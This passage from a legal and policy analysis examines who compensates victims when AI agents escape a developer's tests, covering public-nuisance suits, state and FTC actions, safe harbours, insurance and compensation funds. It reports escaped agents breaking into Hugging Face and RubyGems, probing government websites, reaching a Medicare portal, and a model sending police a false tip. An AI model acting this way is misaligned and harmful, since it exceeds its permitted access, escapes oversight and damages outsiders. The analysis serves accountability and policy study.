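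Pusateri's main reply is that the suit appears to single out OpenAI over a challenge that every major lab has identified. This is a weak legal defence, for the same reason that industry custom does not by itself excuse negligence, but it is a better policy argument. An injunction would bind only OpenAI, which would have to compete with developers under no such order. Bonta could also sue the other labs that have reported intrusions, or use an order against OpenAI as the model for settlements with them.

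### Whether escaped agents are a public nuisance

California's Civil Code defines a nuisance to include anything that harms health or obstructs the free use of property so as to interfere with the comfortable enjoyment of life or property. A nuisance is public if it affects a whole community or a considerable number of people at once. Traditional examples are a blocked highway and gunpowder stored near houses.

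It is uncertain whether a hack counts as a public nuisance. The commentary to the Restatement (Second) of Torts distinguishes a right that the public shares, such as the use of a road, from a right that each person has separately, such as the right not to be assaulted. OpenAI could argue that Hugging Face's right to keep intruders off its servers is of the separate kind, even if many other companies have the same right. The state has a stronger argument about RubyGems, because programmers in many companies depend on it, so a halt in registrations resembles a blocked road more than a burglary.

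Some courts have resisted extending the doctrine. In 2021 Oklahoma's Supreme Court threw out a $465 million opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson, partly because a manufacturer no longer controls its product after selling it. OpenAI had not sold the agents. It was running them itself and could have stopped the test, so its position is closer to that of the person storing the gunpowder.

A more helpful precedent for California is *People v. ConAgra* (2017). A state appeals court held three companies liable for a public nuisance because they had promoted lead paint for use inside homes while knowing it was hazardous. The local governments that sued did not have to show that the companies knew which children the paint would poison. By analogy, Bonta may have to prove that OpenAI knew its tests endangered outsiders, but not that it knew about any particular break-in.

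OpenAI can also argue that the danger has passed, because it has strengthened its safeguards since July. Courts normally grant an injunction only if the wrong is likely to continue or recur. The October report about disabled monitoring may therefore matter more to an injunction request than the details of the July attack.

### The special-injury rule

A private person can sue over a public nuisance only if it causes them a special injury, meaning one different in kind from what everyone else suffers. The rule comes from a sixteenth-century English case about an obstructed road, in which one judge gave the example of a ditch dug across a highway. Everyone has to go round the ditch, and if each of them could sue, the person who dug it would face endless claims. But a rider who falls into it at night has suffered a different kind of injury and can sue.

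Section 3493 of California's Civil Code preserves the rule. In *Koll-Irvine v. County of Orange* (1994), property owners sued over fuel tanks at a nearby airport and lost because the public in the area faced the same risk of fire and explosion. In *Birke v. Oakwood Worldwide* (2009), an appeals court let a young girl with asthma sue over tobacco smoke in the outdoor areas of her apartment complex. Many residents breathed the smoke, but it had made her ill, and the court reasoned that a personal injury is still special even if other people might suffer it too.

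Hugging Face would probably qualify to sue for public nuisance, because it had to rebuild machines and replace credentials and most internet users did not. A programmer who couldn't register with RubyGems for a few days probably would not, because everyone else who tried to register had the same problem. A shop that bought better security after reading about the attacks would have almost no chance. A claimant who qualifies can seek damages and an order to end the nuisance, but must still persuade the court that a computer intrusion is a nuisance.

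### What a victim can get from the state's case

California is asking for several remedies, and few of them would pay the organisations that agents broke into.

| Remedy | What it does | Who benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Abatement | Ends the nuisance, sometimes at the defendant's expense | Everyone exposed to the danger |
| Injunction | Changes how OpenAI develops and tests models | Everyone exposed to the danger |
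| Civil penalties | Up to $2,500 for each violation of the Unfair Competition Law | State and county governments |
| Restitution | Returns money or property that OpenAI obtained by unfair competition | The people it came from |
| Disgorgement | Takes the profits of the unlawful practice | A state fund for victims of consumer fraud |

The size of the penalties depends on what the judge counts as a violation, and judges have a lot of discretion. Hugging Face logged about 17,600 actions by the agents. At up to $2,500 per violation, the maximum would be $44 million if each action were a violation, and $2,500 if the whole attack were a single violation. In a case about pelvic mesh implants, California's courts counted each misleading marketing communication as a violation and made Johnson & Johnson pay $302 million. Bonta could ask for a similar count of OpenAI's statements about safety, but none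 of the money would go to Hugging Face.

Restitution fits these losses badly because the victims paid their own engineers and consultants, not OpenAI. Someone whose account the agents used to store data might argue that OpenAI obtained computing resources from that account, but the sum would probably be small.

Abatement could be worth more. In the lead paint case, the trial judge ordered the companies to put $1.15 billion into a fund to make homes safe. The appeals court narrowed the order, and the parties later settled for $305 million. A judge could similarly make OpenAI pay to find and remove malicious packages that its agents had left on other people's systems. But such a fund pays for removing a danger that still exists, so a company that has already cleaned its own systems would probably not be reimbursed.

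An injunction could require independent inspections of OpenAI's tests, which would also help a victim who fears a second intrusion. Johnson notes that METR has told Congress that many leading developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test, or on prompts to restrain them. A judge could also require human supervision. The attorney general's office could check OpenAI's compliance better than most victims could.

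Public cases can also make evidence public. Minnesota's lawsuit against the tobacco industry ended in 1998 with a settlement of more than $6 billion and a public archive of tens of millions of pages of company documents. The payments went to the state and a health insurer, so smokers still had to sue for themselves, but their lawyers could use the documents. If California obtains OpenAI's internal messages from May to July and they become public, a victim could learn who knew about the earlier escapes without paying for the search.

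A victory at trial would help victims even more. Under issue preclusion, a company that has fully contested a point and lost usually can't contest it again when someone else sues. A finding that the July attack was foreseeable could save Hugging Face much of the work of proving negligence. But large public cases often settle, and a settlement would normally contain no such finding. Waiting for the outcome is also risky, because a state's suit does not normally pause the deadlines for private claims, and California's case could outlast the two or three years that victims have to sue under the hacking statutes.

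### Florida and the other states

Before the July attack, Florida had sued OpenAI and, personally, its chief executive, Sam Altman, over the safety of ChatGPT. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) lists claims for deceptive trade practices, negligence, strict liability, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance. Florida is asking for damages, an injunction, the surrender of profits and penalties of up to $10,000 per violation. In mid-September, Dickerson's *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court* (2026) reported that a judge had returned the case to state court after it spent part of the summer in federal court.

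On 28 September Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked for a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI developing new models without independent safety guardrails and to keep minors off ChatGPT. He cited the escaped agents' actions as evidence, including the attacks on Hugging Face and RubyGems, attempts to hack US government websites, and an agent's access to Australia's Medicare statistics portal (Stan, 2026, *Stop calling it safe*). Walker and Lotz (2026), in *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development*, summarise his position as a claim that OpenAI cannot properly regulate its own technology. In the motion, Uthmeier also relies on Altman's public support for slowing down, and says that the defendants "have asked the government to tie them to the mast."

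A temporary injunction would act much faster than a trial and would protect strangers as well as ChatGPT's users. But Florida built its case around the chatbot's effects on its users, especially children, and a judge may doubt that those claims justify controlling how OpenAI tests unreleased models in California. Public support for a slower pace also doesn't amount to consent to a court order. The court appears not to have ruled on the motion by early December.

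Boone counts at least eight other states that were already suing OpenAI when California filed. Those suits claim that its chatbot hurts children and gives adults dangerous advice. California's appears to be the only state suit that is mainly about escaped agents.

### The Federal Trade Commission and the White House task force

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer protection law, confirmed in late September that it was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic (Associated Press, *FTC is Investigating OpenAI and Anthropic Over Possible risks to Consumers*, 2026). Curi (2026) reported in *Scoop* that the FTC sent both companies civil investigative demands, which work like subpoenas, on 14 October. A person familiar with the investigation told her that each demand was more than 50 pages long and that the FTC was asking for documents on security incidents, safeguards,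 marketing and privacy. The FTC also planned to make senior executives testify.

The FTC can act against unfair practices, which federal law defines as those likely to cause consumers substantial injury that they can't reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by the practice's benefits. It used this power against the hotel company Wyndham after hackers stole guests' card details, and in 2015 a federal appeals court upheld its authority over poor data security. But Wyndham had failed to protect its own customers from outside hackers, whereas OpenAI's agents did the hacking themselves, and the organisations they hit were not necessarily OpenAI's customers. The FTC might therefore have to focus on individuals whose records the agents reached, or on misleading claims in OpenAI's marketing.

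The FTC is unlikely to recover much for victims. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court removed the agency's quickest way of getting money back for consumers. The FTC also usually cannot fine a company for a first unfair practice, and it keeps most of the information it collects confidential unless it brings a case. Its orders can still be useful, since they often last 20 years and each violation can carry a penalty of more than $50,000.

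The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, also co-chairs the Super Intelligence Force, the AI task force that President Trump set up in October. After Anthropic disclosed that its models had sent a false tip to police, the task force told all AI companies to report incidents immediately and repair the damage. If that includes compensating outsiders, it would be the most useful federal step for victims so far. But the instruction's legal basis is unclear, and a victim probably could not enforce it in court.

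### Immunity in return for audits and disclosure

If public authorities supervise developers directly, victims' suits may seem less necessary. Some proposals would therefore offer a safe harbour that protects developers from some or all private claims if they submit to outside audits and disclose their incidents.

Supporters argue that auditors can examine a test environment before anything escapes from it, whereas jurors see it only afterwards and may find a mistake obvious in hindsight. Companies can also learn what they have to do from a published standard, while negligence law may take years to settle the question. Immunity from suits could also make companies more candid. OpenAI published a detailed account of its missed warnings, and claimants now use it against the company, so a lawyer might well advise the next developer to disclose less.

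*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by Dean Ball, a policy analyst who later advised the White House, proposes that private bodies under government oversight certify developers that choose to take part. In exchange, those developers would be protected from tort claims over their customers' misuse of a model. Senator Cynthia Lummis proposed a narrower exchange in her RISE Act of 2025, which would protect developers when professionals, such as doctors, use a model in their work, provided the developers publish technical information about it.

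Both proposals assume that someone other than the developer made the choice that led to harm. That assumption makes some sense when a customer misuses a model or a doctor relies on it too readily, but nobody outside OpenAI chose to run the July test. A safe harbour for in-house escapes would need a different justification.

The main objection is that a safe harbour removes the victim's remedy under a bargain the victim had no part in. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), for example, a balloon catheter burst in Charles Riegel's artery, and the Supreme Court held that he and his wife could not sue the manufacturer under state law over the catheter's safety because federal regulators had approved the design. Regulators had at least reviewed the device for the benefit of patients like Riegel, whereas a company that an escaped agent hacks may have had no stake in the test.

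Audits can also miss decisions made between inspections. OpenAI resumed its evaluations two days after taking a compromised system offline in July, and an inspection every six months would probably not have caught that decision. If certification had given OpenAI full immunity, Hugging Face would have had no claim, however poor the decision was.

How much victims would lose depends on which liability rule the safe harbour replaces. Ohio has had a limited version for data breaches since 2018. A hacked company can defend itself against certain tort claims by showing that its security programme followed a recognised standard. If developers had a similar defence with a demanding standard, suits would often end the same way as under negligence law. Victims would lose far more if the safe harbour replaced strict liability.

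American aviation law encourages disclosure without barring victims' suits. Pilots who promptly report an accidental breach of the rules through a NASA programme can usually avoid a penalty from the aviation regulator. Federal law also keeps the National Transportation Safety Board's conclusions about an accident out of damages suits, though injured passengers can still prove the facts in other ways. Congress could give an AI developer's incident reports similar protection, but victims would then have to prove independently some of the facts that OpenAI has published voluntarily.

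### Federal policy and the bills in Congress

The Trump administration says it prefers lawsuits to new rules. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House AI adviser David Sacks both think existing liability law works better. Bessent, who opposes the exemption he says AI labs want, told Congress that the best guarantee of safety is for creators to be "liable for what they build and generate". According to Tucker, Attorney General Todd Blanche has said the Justice Department has no plans to regulate AI but will investigate anyone in the industry who breaks criminal law.

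Relying on lawsuits without changing the law works only if existing law makes developers pay. Stanciuc also quotes Weil's warning that an agent could do something that would be a crime for a human, "and yet no one could be liable under current law." If he is right, this policy would leave some victims with neither compensation nor a regulator to protect them.

Tucker compares the likely fight in Congress to the one over section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, which protects internet platforms from liability for what their users post. Platforms did not have to accept audits or publish safety reports to get that protection. A similar law for AI developers would be worse for victims than the conditional safe harbours, because victims would lose their claims without the public getting any supervision in exchange.

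In June Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft that would suspend state laws on AI development for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported. In return, the largest developers would undergo audits twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Labour unions, consumer advocates and House Democrats objected. A pause on state AI laws would not necessarily block ordinary negligence claims, but in *Riegel* the Supreme Court read a similar restriction on state "requirements" to include such claims. Victims would therefore want a clause that expressly preserves tort claims.

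A Senate draft bill from September combines both approaches. It would create a duty of care for AI companies, allow the government to block unsafe models and override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). A federal duty could help victims whose losses current negligence law doesn't cover, but only if they can sue for breach of it. The override might remove California's section 1714.46, which bars defendants from blaming an AI's autonomy.

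Two other proposals would help victims sue. Stanciuc describes a bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy that would make developers liable if they failed to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking abilities. In October Trahan released a draft bill that would make developers liable even if they had taken reasonable care. Her draft would do more for victims of an escape from a well-run test, because under the Hawley-Murphy bill the developer could still win by showing that its limits were reasonable.

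Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found in mid-September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. One of them, apparently the FRONTIER Act, would require outside audits and incident reports. Bills that do not pass before the current Congress ends in early January will expire, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November and are preparing legislation on independent testing and company liability, according to EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026). Any bill would need the president's signature or a two-thirds majority in each chamber to override a veto. Trump has resisted calls for greater oversight, so a bill that only makes developers liable may have a better chance than one that also gives a regulator new powers.

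## The case for compulsory insurance and compensation funds

Making developers liable helps victims only if the developers can pay the damages a court might award. A defendant that cannot pay is called judgment-proof. *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI* (Weil, Pistillo and colleagues, 2024) suggests that compulsory insurance for developers or users of AI could guarantee victims a minimum level of compensation, as compulsory motor insurance does for victims of road accidents.

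The largest developers are not judgment-proof in any ordinary sense. Anthropic has about $131 billion on hand, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a reading of the prospectus for its planned stock market listing. It could easily pay a repair bill like Hugging Face's. The argument is stronger when a start-up with a few million dollars in the bank tests a powerful open-weight model, or when the harm is catastrophic. Weil and colleagues mention possible damages in the hundreds of billions of dollars if an AI system running critical infrastructure failed.

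Supporters also point out that a rich developer can contest a claim for years, while the victim has to pay its engineers this month. An insurer or a fund can pay the victim first and argue with the developer later.

### The victim's own cyber policy

Most organisations that insure against hacking buy a cyber policy. One part covers the organisation's own losses, such as forensic specialists' fees, the cost of restoring data and lost income. Another part pays if customers sue the organisation because a hacker accessed their data. The policyholder only has to show that the event and the loss fall within the policy's wording, not that anyone was careless.

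Existing cyber insurance may not cover harm caused by an escaped agent. Rosanes reports in *OpenAI's rogue AI agents expose a gap in cyber coverage* that most current policies require either an unauthorised human intruder or malicious code deployed by a human attacker. An agent that breaks in without instructions may meet neither condition. The law firm Browne Jacobson, in *When AI goes off-script*, also considers it far from clear that an autonomous agent's act triggers existing cover.

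Hugging Face would still have a reasonable claim. Its intruders came from outside and got in partly through an exploit of the way its servers process datasets, and that exploit looks a lot like malicious code. American courts also tend to read ambiguous wording against the insurer that wrote it. A policy that covers any "unauthorised access", whoever or whatever gains it, would be easier to claim under. Hugging Face has not disclosed a claim, so the public does not know whether an insurer has accepted or refused one.

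### One claim from notice to subrogation

Suppose an escaped agent breaks into a medium-sized software company. The company spends $1 million to hire outside specialists and rebuild its machines, and its staff spend $500,000 worth of time on the response. Its cyber policy has a $100,000 deductible.

The harmed company first has to notify its insurer, usually promptly and often before it hires specialists the insurer hasn't approved. It may not yet know who attacked it. Cameron points out in *The five-day gap* that victims such as Hugging Face may have to notify insurers and regulators before they have the facts needed to classify the incident. The classification can affect coverage. Since 2023, for example, Lloyd's of London has required its insurers to exclude some attacks backed by foreign states. A sensible notice therefore describes what happened on the machines and leaves the attacker's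 identity open.

The insurer then checks the invoices against the policy. Cyber policies typically don't cover the ordinary salaries of the victim's employees, so the insurer pays $1 million less the deductible, or $900,000, leaving the company to bear the remaining $600,000.

After paying the company, the insurer can sue the developer by subrogation, which means it takes over the company's claim, including any weaknesses. If negligence law doesn't compensate the company for copied files, it won't compensate the insurer either, and the developer can still argue that the company left its passwords exposed. The deadline for suing doesn't restart.

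Suppose the developer settles for $1 million. California's usual rule is that the policyholder must be fully compensated before the insurer shares in the money, so the company gets the $600,000 it is still missing and the insurer gets $400,000. But a policy can override this rule if its wording is clear. If it gives the insurer first claim on any recovery, the insurer gets $900,000 and the company gets $100,000.

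A victim can also defeat its insurer's claim against the developer by settling with the developer. Policies normally forbid the policyholder to give up its rights against whoever caused the loss, and a victim that does so may have to repay the insurer. If Hugging Face traded its claims for the computing power Delangue requested, it would be wise to ask its insurer first.

Subrogation could still produce the first real damages case over an escaped agent, because an insurer has no partnership with the developer to protect. Subrogation would not help the owner of a small website who lost $1,500 of staff time, since a loss that small usually falls below the deductible.

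### The developer's liability policies

A developer's liability insurance pays claims that other people bring against the developer, but a victim usually can't collect from the insurer until the victim has won or settled a case against the developer.

A developer may have three kinds of policy, but none is well suited to an escape. Commercial general liability insurance, the basic policy most American businesses carry, covers bodily injury and damage to tangible property, and the standard form does not count electronic data as tangible. Technology errors and omissions insurance covers mistakes in products and services for customers, but OpenAI ran the July test for itself. The liability part of a cyber policy is the closest match, because it often covers claims that the policyholder's poor security let an attack pass through its systems to someone else's. But according to Rosanes, standard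 cyber policies typically exclude or don't address harm the policyholder's own AI does to outsiders. OpenAI has not disclosed whether any insurer has agreed to cover the July incident.

Until recently, general liability policies rarely mentioned AI, so any cover for it was implicit. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, calls this "silent AI" and describes how it is ending. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts the forms most general liability insurers use, introduced an optional exclusion, form CG4047, that removes cover for injury and damage "arising out of" generative AI. The form defines generative AI broadly enough to include any trained system that can produce text or code.

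This exclusion makes little difference for the known intrusions, because general liability policies didn't cover copied data anyway. It would matter much more if an agent disabled the lifts in an office building and hurt a visitor. The developer might have no cover for the visitor's claim. The building's owner might not either if its policy contained the same exclusion, because the injury would arise out of generative AI, even if someone else's.

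*Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reported in November that exclusions are spreading to other policies too, including errors and omissions cover. The law firm Fenwick warns that insurers are narrowing each type of policy independently, so a company may hold several policies and find that none covers a claim. The changes can be hard to spot because an insurer may revise a definition in its basic form without adding a clause labelled as an AI exclusion.

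The July incidents prompted insurers to review their wording. *As AI agents go rogue, cyber insurers are adapting their policies* (2026), a Reuters report carried by BNN Bloomberg in late August, lists MSIG, QBE and Beazley among them. One question is whether an autonomous system fits the traditional definition of a cyber attacker. The reviews could help victims if insurers state plainly that they cover such attacks, but could hurt them if insurers add more exclusions. *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that a think tank found the market split in September, with most insurers still silent on AI.

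Some insurers sell cover designed for AI. Rosanes lists products from Armilla, Munich Re, Coalition, AXA XL and Hiscox, among others, and S&P Global reported that the start-up Testudo launched one for generative AI. Most of these products pay out when a model performs badly or produces false information. None was designed specifically for an agent that escapes from its developer. Hinton (2026) reports in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* that Erin Kenneally, whose company supplies data to insurers, thinks insurers are excluding AI from policies faster than they are adding cover for it.

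### What OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed

The only published figure for a leading developer's insurance cover is disputed. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had secured up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks. Another person told the newspaper the sum was much lower, as Insurance Journal (2025) noted, but everyone agreed that it fell far short of the copyright claims OpenAI faced. OpenAI may have changed its cover since, and nobody has said publicly whether those policies would pay for harm caused by an escaped agent.

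Even $300 million would be ample for the intrusions known so far, if it were available. But liability policies usually cap the total they pay each year, so a victim of an escaped agent could compete for the same money with authors and the families suing over ChatGPT. Many cyber and errors-and-omissions policies also deduct the policyholder's defense costs from that limit.

In the prospectus it filed on 26 October 2026, Anthropic warned that a single insurer, or even the whole industry, might lack the capacity or expertise to cover the harm from a severe AI incident (EconoTimes, *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity*, 2026). It also acknowledged that its present policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" (Zeballos-Roig, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*, 2026). Companies list even remote risks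 in a prospectus, partly to protect themselves from shareholders' lawsuits, so these warnings are not forecasts. Anthropic does not appear to have published the limits of its policies.

Anthropic has already had to pay part of a large claim itself, because insurance did not cover all of its $1.5 billion copyright settlement, according to Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds* reported that OpenAI has considered setting aside some of its investors' money for lawsuits. This kind of self-insurance protects victims only if the money is legally reserved for them. Otherwise the developer can spend it on chips, and if the developer goes bankrupt, its secured lenders will be paid first.

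### Deliberate wrongdoing and punitive damages

A victim who accuses a developer of intentional hacking may jeopardize the developer's insurance coverage for the claim. Under section 533 of California's Insurance Code, an insurer is not liable for a loss caused by the policyholder's wilful act, although it must still pay for negligence. The parties can't contract around this rule, which is meant to stop people from insuring themselves against the consequences of wrongs they intend to commit.

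Insurance can cover harm caused by recklessness, at least for compensatory damages. In *Peterson v. Superior Court* (1982), a passenger sued a driver who had allegedly been drunk and speeding. California's Supreme Court thought an insurer could cover the passenger's compensatory damages but not punitive damages, because punitive damages do little to punish a defendant if someone else pays them. Many other states allow companies to insure against punitive damages.

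A developer's liability insurance may cover harm that its agent caused deliberately. In *Liberty Surplus v. Ledesma & Meyer* (2018), a construction company's employee had sexually abused a student at a school where the company was working. The court held that the company's careless hiring and supervision could still be an "accident" under its liability policy, even though the abuse was deliberate. A developer could likewise argue that its careless containment was an accident, whatever the agent intended. Courts have also held that section 533 of the California Insurance Code, which bars coverage for an insured's willful acts, does not apply to an employer that is liable only because of what its employee did.

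Proof that a developer's staff knew about an intrusion can make the victim less likely to be paid. If LASST proved that OpenAI's staff knew the agents were in Hugging Face's systems, Hugging Face could more easily win a claim under the hacking statutes, but OpenAI's insurers could more easily refuse to pay. OpenAI could probably pay the damages itself. A small developer might not be able to, so its victim could win a larger judgment but collect less money.

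Claimants' lawyers deal with this problem by pleading negligence as well. In California, an insurer generally has to defend the whole lawsuit if any part of it is potentially covered. Many cyber and professional policies also withdraw cover for deliberate wrongdoing only after a court's final decision. This gives both sides a reason to settle before a judge or jury decides what the developer knew.

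Section 533.5 bars insurers from paying fines, penalties or restitution when the attorney general sues under the Unfair Competition Law. OpenAI would therefore have to pay any civil penalties California wins in such a suit with its own money.

### Why escapes are hard to price

To set a premium, an insurer estimates how often a loss will happen and how much it will cost. Car insurers have millions of past crashes to learn from. For escaped agents, there are reports of incidents but hardly any paid claims. METR, for instance, documented 44 cases of misaligned behaviour across the major developers in May, according to Rosanes. Such a list helps an underwriter estimate how often agents misbehave, but it is almost no help in estimating what a court would make the developer pay. The models also change every few months, so last year's record may be a poor guide to next year's risk. EconoFact names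 the lack of reliable data on past incidents as one reason insurers doubt they can cover large AI losses.

Insurers also face the risk that many losses will happen together. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1% chance of losing $1 million in a year. The expected total is 1,000 × 0.01 × $1 million = $10 million. If the losses are independent, the total will nearly always be below $20 million, which the insurer can plan for. Now suppose the losses all come from one agent exploiting a flaw in software that all 1,000 companies use. Each company still has a 1% chance of a loss and the expected total is still $10 million, but in one year out of a hundred the insurer must pay $1 billion. It must hold far more capital for the same average loss, so it will charge higher premiums or refuse coverage.

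Escaped agents can easily produce losses of the second kind. The same agents entered accounts on several services in July, and an attack on a repository like RubyGems can affect every company that downloads code from it. Lyons makes a similar point about ordinary business AI, noting that one misconfigured inspection system can pass thousands of defective products before anybody notices.

Insurers disagree about whether these problems make the risk uninsurable. *The coverage gap* contrasts large insurers, which see too little data and too much correlation between losses, with specialist firms that think they can manage the risk by defining their cover narrowly and setting requirements for how customers run their AI. Browne Jacobson suggests asking whether a named person is accountable for each autonomous system and what prevents the system from going beyond its task. A developer could answer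 those questions about a test environment, which may be easier to insure than a model that millions of people use. But narrow cover is less useful to victims, because the rare event an insurer most wants to exclude may be the one that bankrupts the developer.

### Three designs for a guarantee

Compulsory car insurance is the simplest model. Since 2025 Californian drivers have had to carry at least $30,000 of cover for injury to one person, $60,000 for all injuries in an accident and $15,000 for property damage. A closer precedent for AI testing is California's requirement that companies show they can pay $5 million in damages, through insurance, a bond or their own assets, before they test self-driving cars on public roads. A similar rule for tests of hacking agents would cover the imaginary software company's $1.5 million. The victim would still have to prove that the developer was legally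 responsible, because compulsory insurance guarantees the money without changing who is liable.

The nuclear industry has a larger system with two layers. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 because companies would not build reactors if they could be ruined by an accident. The operator of each large nuclear plant must now buy $500 million of liability insurance. If an accident costs more, every reactor operator in the country must contribute up to about $158 million per reactor, plus a possible 5% surcharge, in yearly instalments of no more than about $25 million. With roughly 95 reactors in the scheme, the two layers come to about $16 billion. Liability is capped at that total, and Congress has promised only to consider what else to do for victims.

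Victims of a nuclear accident don't have to prove fault if the Nuclear Regulatory Commission declares an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence", because operators must then waive most of their defences. The Commission did not declare one after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. Even so, insurance adjusters quickly advanced living expenses to families who had left the area, and later reimbursed hundreds of people for lost wages. The insurers eventually paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs.

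Cristian Trout applied this approach to AI in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024). He proposed that developers of the most advanced models carry compulsory insurance and be strictly liable, up to a limit, for events that cause a catastrophe or easily could have. The July intrusion might qualify, depending on how a legislature defined a near-catastrophe.

A compensation fund would pay victims directly. Haykel (2025), in *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, calls no-fault schemes the "net", with liability as the stick and immunity as the carrot. The US Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund shows how such a fund could work for escaped agents. It has long drawn much of its money from a tax on oil. Someone harmed by a spill normally claims from the polluter first, and can go to the fund if the polluter hasn't settled within 90 days. The fund can compensate a fisherman for lost income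 even if the oil never touched his boat, and then seek repayment from the polluter.

A fund like that would suit victims with small losses that neither insurance nor lawsuits cover. EconoTimes puts Anthropic's revenue for the first half of 2026 at about $16.3 billion. A 0.1% levy on that revenue alone would have raised about $16 million, more than five times the $3 million needed to pay 2,000 website owners $1,500 each. Claimants would still need to show that an escaped agent had caused their loss, or the fund would attract claims for unexplained hacks.

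The table shows how each design might work for escaped agents.

| Design | Who pays | Who is paid without proving fault | Where the cap falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory cover, as for cars | Each developer, through its own premiums or reserves | Nobody, unless the law also imposes strict liability | On the insurer's payment; the developer owes the rest |
| Layered cover, as for nuclear plants | The developer's insurer first, then all developers | Victims of an event that a regulator declares serious enough | On the developers' total liability; victims bear the rest unless Congress acts |
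| Fund paid for by a levy | All developers, in advance; the fund can then sue the one responsible | Anyone who shows that an escaped agent caused a covered loss | On what the fund pays; victims can sue for the rest if the law preserves their claims |

### Capped liability and cover that nobody sells

Critics of the nuclear model regard its liability cap as a subsidy. Suppose a developer's tests carry a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing $50 billion of damage, an expected loss of $5 million a year. If the law caps liability at $10 billion, the developer and its insurers bear only $1 million of that expected loss, and the public bears the other $4 million without being paid for it. The Congressional Budget Office estimated in 2008 that Price-Anderson was worth only about $600,000 a year per reactor, but that figure depended on how likely a severe accident is, and nobody has a comparable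 estimate for AI.

Defenders of a cap can answer that bankruptcy already limits what a company pays. If the developer in the example owned $5 billion, its victims would do better under a funded cap of $10 billion than under unlimited liability. This is a good argument for capping the liability of smaller developers, but it is weaker for a company with $131 billion, whose victims could lose far more from the cap than they gained from the guarantee. A legislature could avoid the problem by requiring a minimum of cover and leaving liability above it unlimited, as it does for drivers. The Supreme Court upheld the cap on nuclear liability in *Duke Power v. Carolina Environmental Study Group* (1978), partly because victims got a reasonably certain source of compensation in return.

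The second layer also depends on having many contributors. If one reactor has an accident, its operator shares the cost with the owners of dozens of others. Only a few companies develop the most capable AI models, so each would have to promise a much larger share. Google might also object to paying for harm caused by OpenAI's test.

A more immediate objection is that developers may not be able to buy the insurance. If the law requires more cover than insurers will sell, the requirement amounts to a ban that insurers administer. Weil accepts this result for systems too dangerous to insure, but insurers might also refuse to cover a fairly safe test because they have no data. Anthropic alone has several times the value of the worldwide cyber insurance market in 2025, estimates of which range from nearly $15 billion (Munich Re, according to BNN Bloomberg) to $22.2 billion (GlobalData, according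 to Rosanes).

Requiring developers to show that they have enough money, from any source, makes more sense than requiring them to buy insurance. A large developer could put cash in a trust for victims, and a smaller one could buy a modest policy or rent a secure test environment from a company that is already insured. These options would not cover catastrophic losses. In 1957, private insurers could offer only $60 million per nuclear plant, and the government supplied another $500 million until the industry could take over. Trout has proposed a government programme for AI risks that no private insurer will accept, with compulsory fees based on experts' estimates of each developer's risk. If those estimates were too low, taxpayers would be subsidising the developers.

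## Which losses can be recovered

Even a developer with plenty of money owes compensation only for the kinds of loss the law recognises. When an agent breaks into a server, the owner usually has to pay for the clean-up, loses business in the meantime, and has to notify the people whose data the agent copied. The agent rarely injures anyone or destroys equipment.

Suppose an escaped agent enters a small software registry, an online library from which programmers download code. The agent corrupts some files, and the registry shuts down for four days. The registry spends $400,000 on incident response: $350,000 to investigate the intrusion and restore its systems, and $50,000 to make its security better than it was before. It loses $100,000 in sales during the shutdown and another $150,000 afterwards because some customers no longer trust it. It also refunds customers $150,000 for the days they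 couldn't use the service. The agent also copied the records of 2,000 employees of companies that use the registry. The registry's expenses, lost sales and refunds total $800,000, and how much it can recover depends heavily on which law it sues under.

### Purely economic loss

The registry's main obstacle in negligence is the rule against recovery for purely economic loss. The leading California case began in October 2015, when an underground gas storage facility near Porter Ranch, a suburb of Los Angeles, started to leak. Southern California Gas took four months to control the leak, and about 15,000 people moved out. A martial arts school, a day care centre and other local businesses sued for the income they lost when their customers left. None claimed injury or property damage. The state Supreme Court held unanimously in *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (Cuéllar, 2019) that the company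 had no duty in negligence to protect them from such losses.

Cuéllar's main reason was that financial losses spread without any natural limit. The businesses proposed to include everyone trading within five miles of the leak. He saw no good reason to compensate a shop 4.9 miles away and refuse one 5.1 miles away, or to refuse the shop's suppliers and staff. He also couldn't find a sensible cutoff date for the losses. Liability on that scale might drive companies out of useful activities, and insurers would struggle to price it. A shop can estimate its possible losses and insure against them. Cuéllar admitted that the rule lets someone with a slight injury sue while a ruined shopkeeper cannot, and called it only the "least-worst rule out there".

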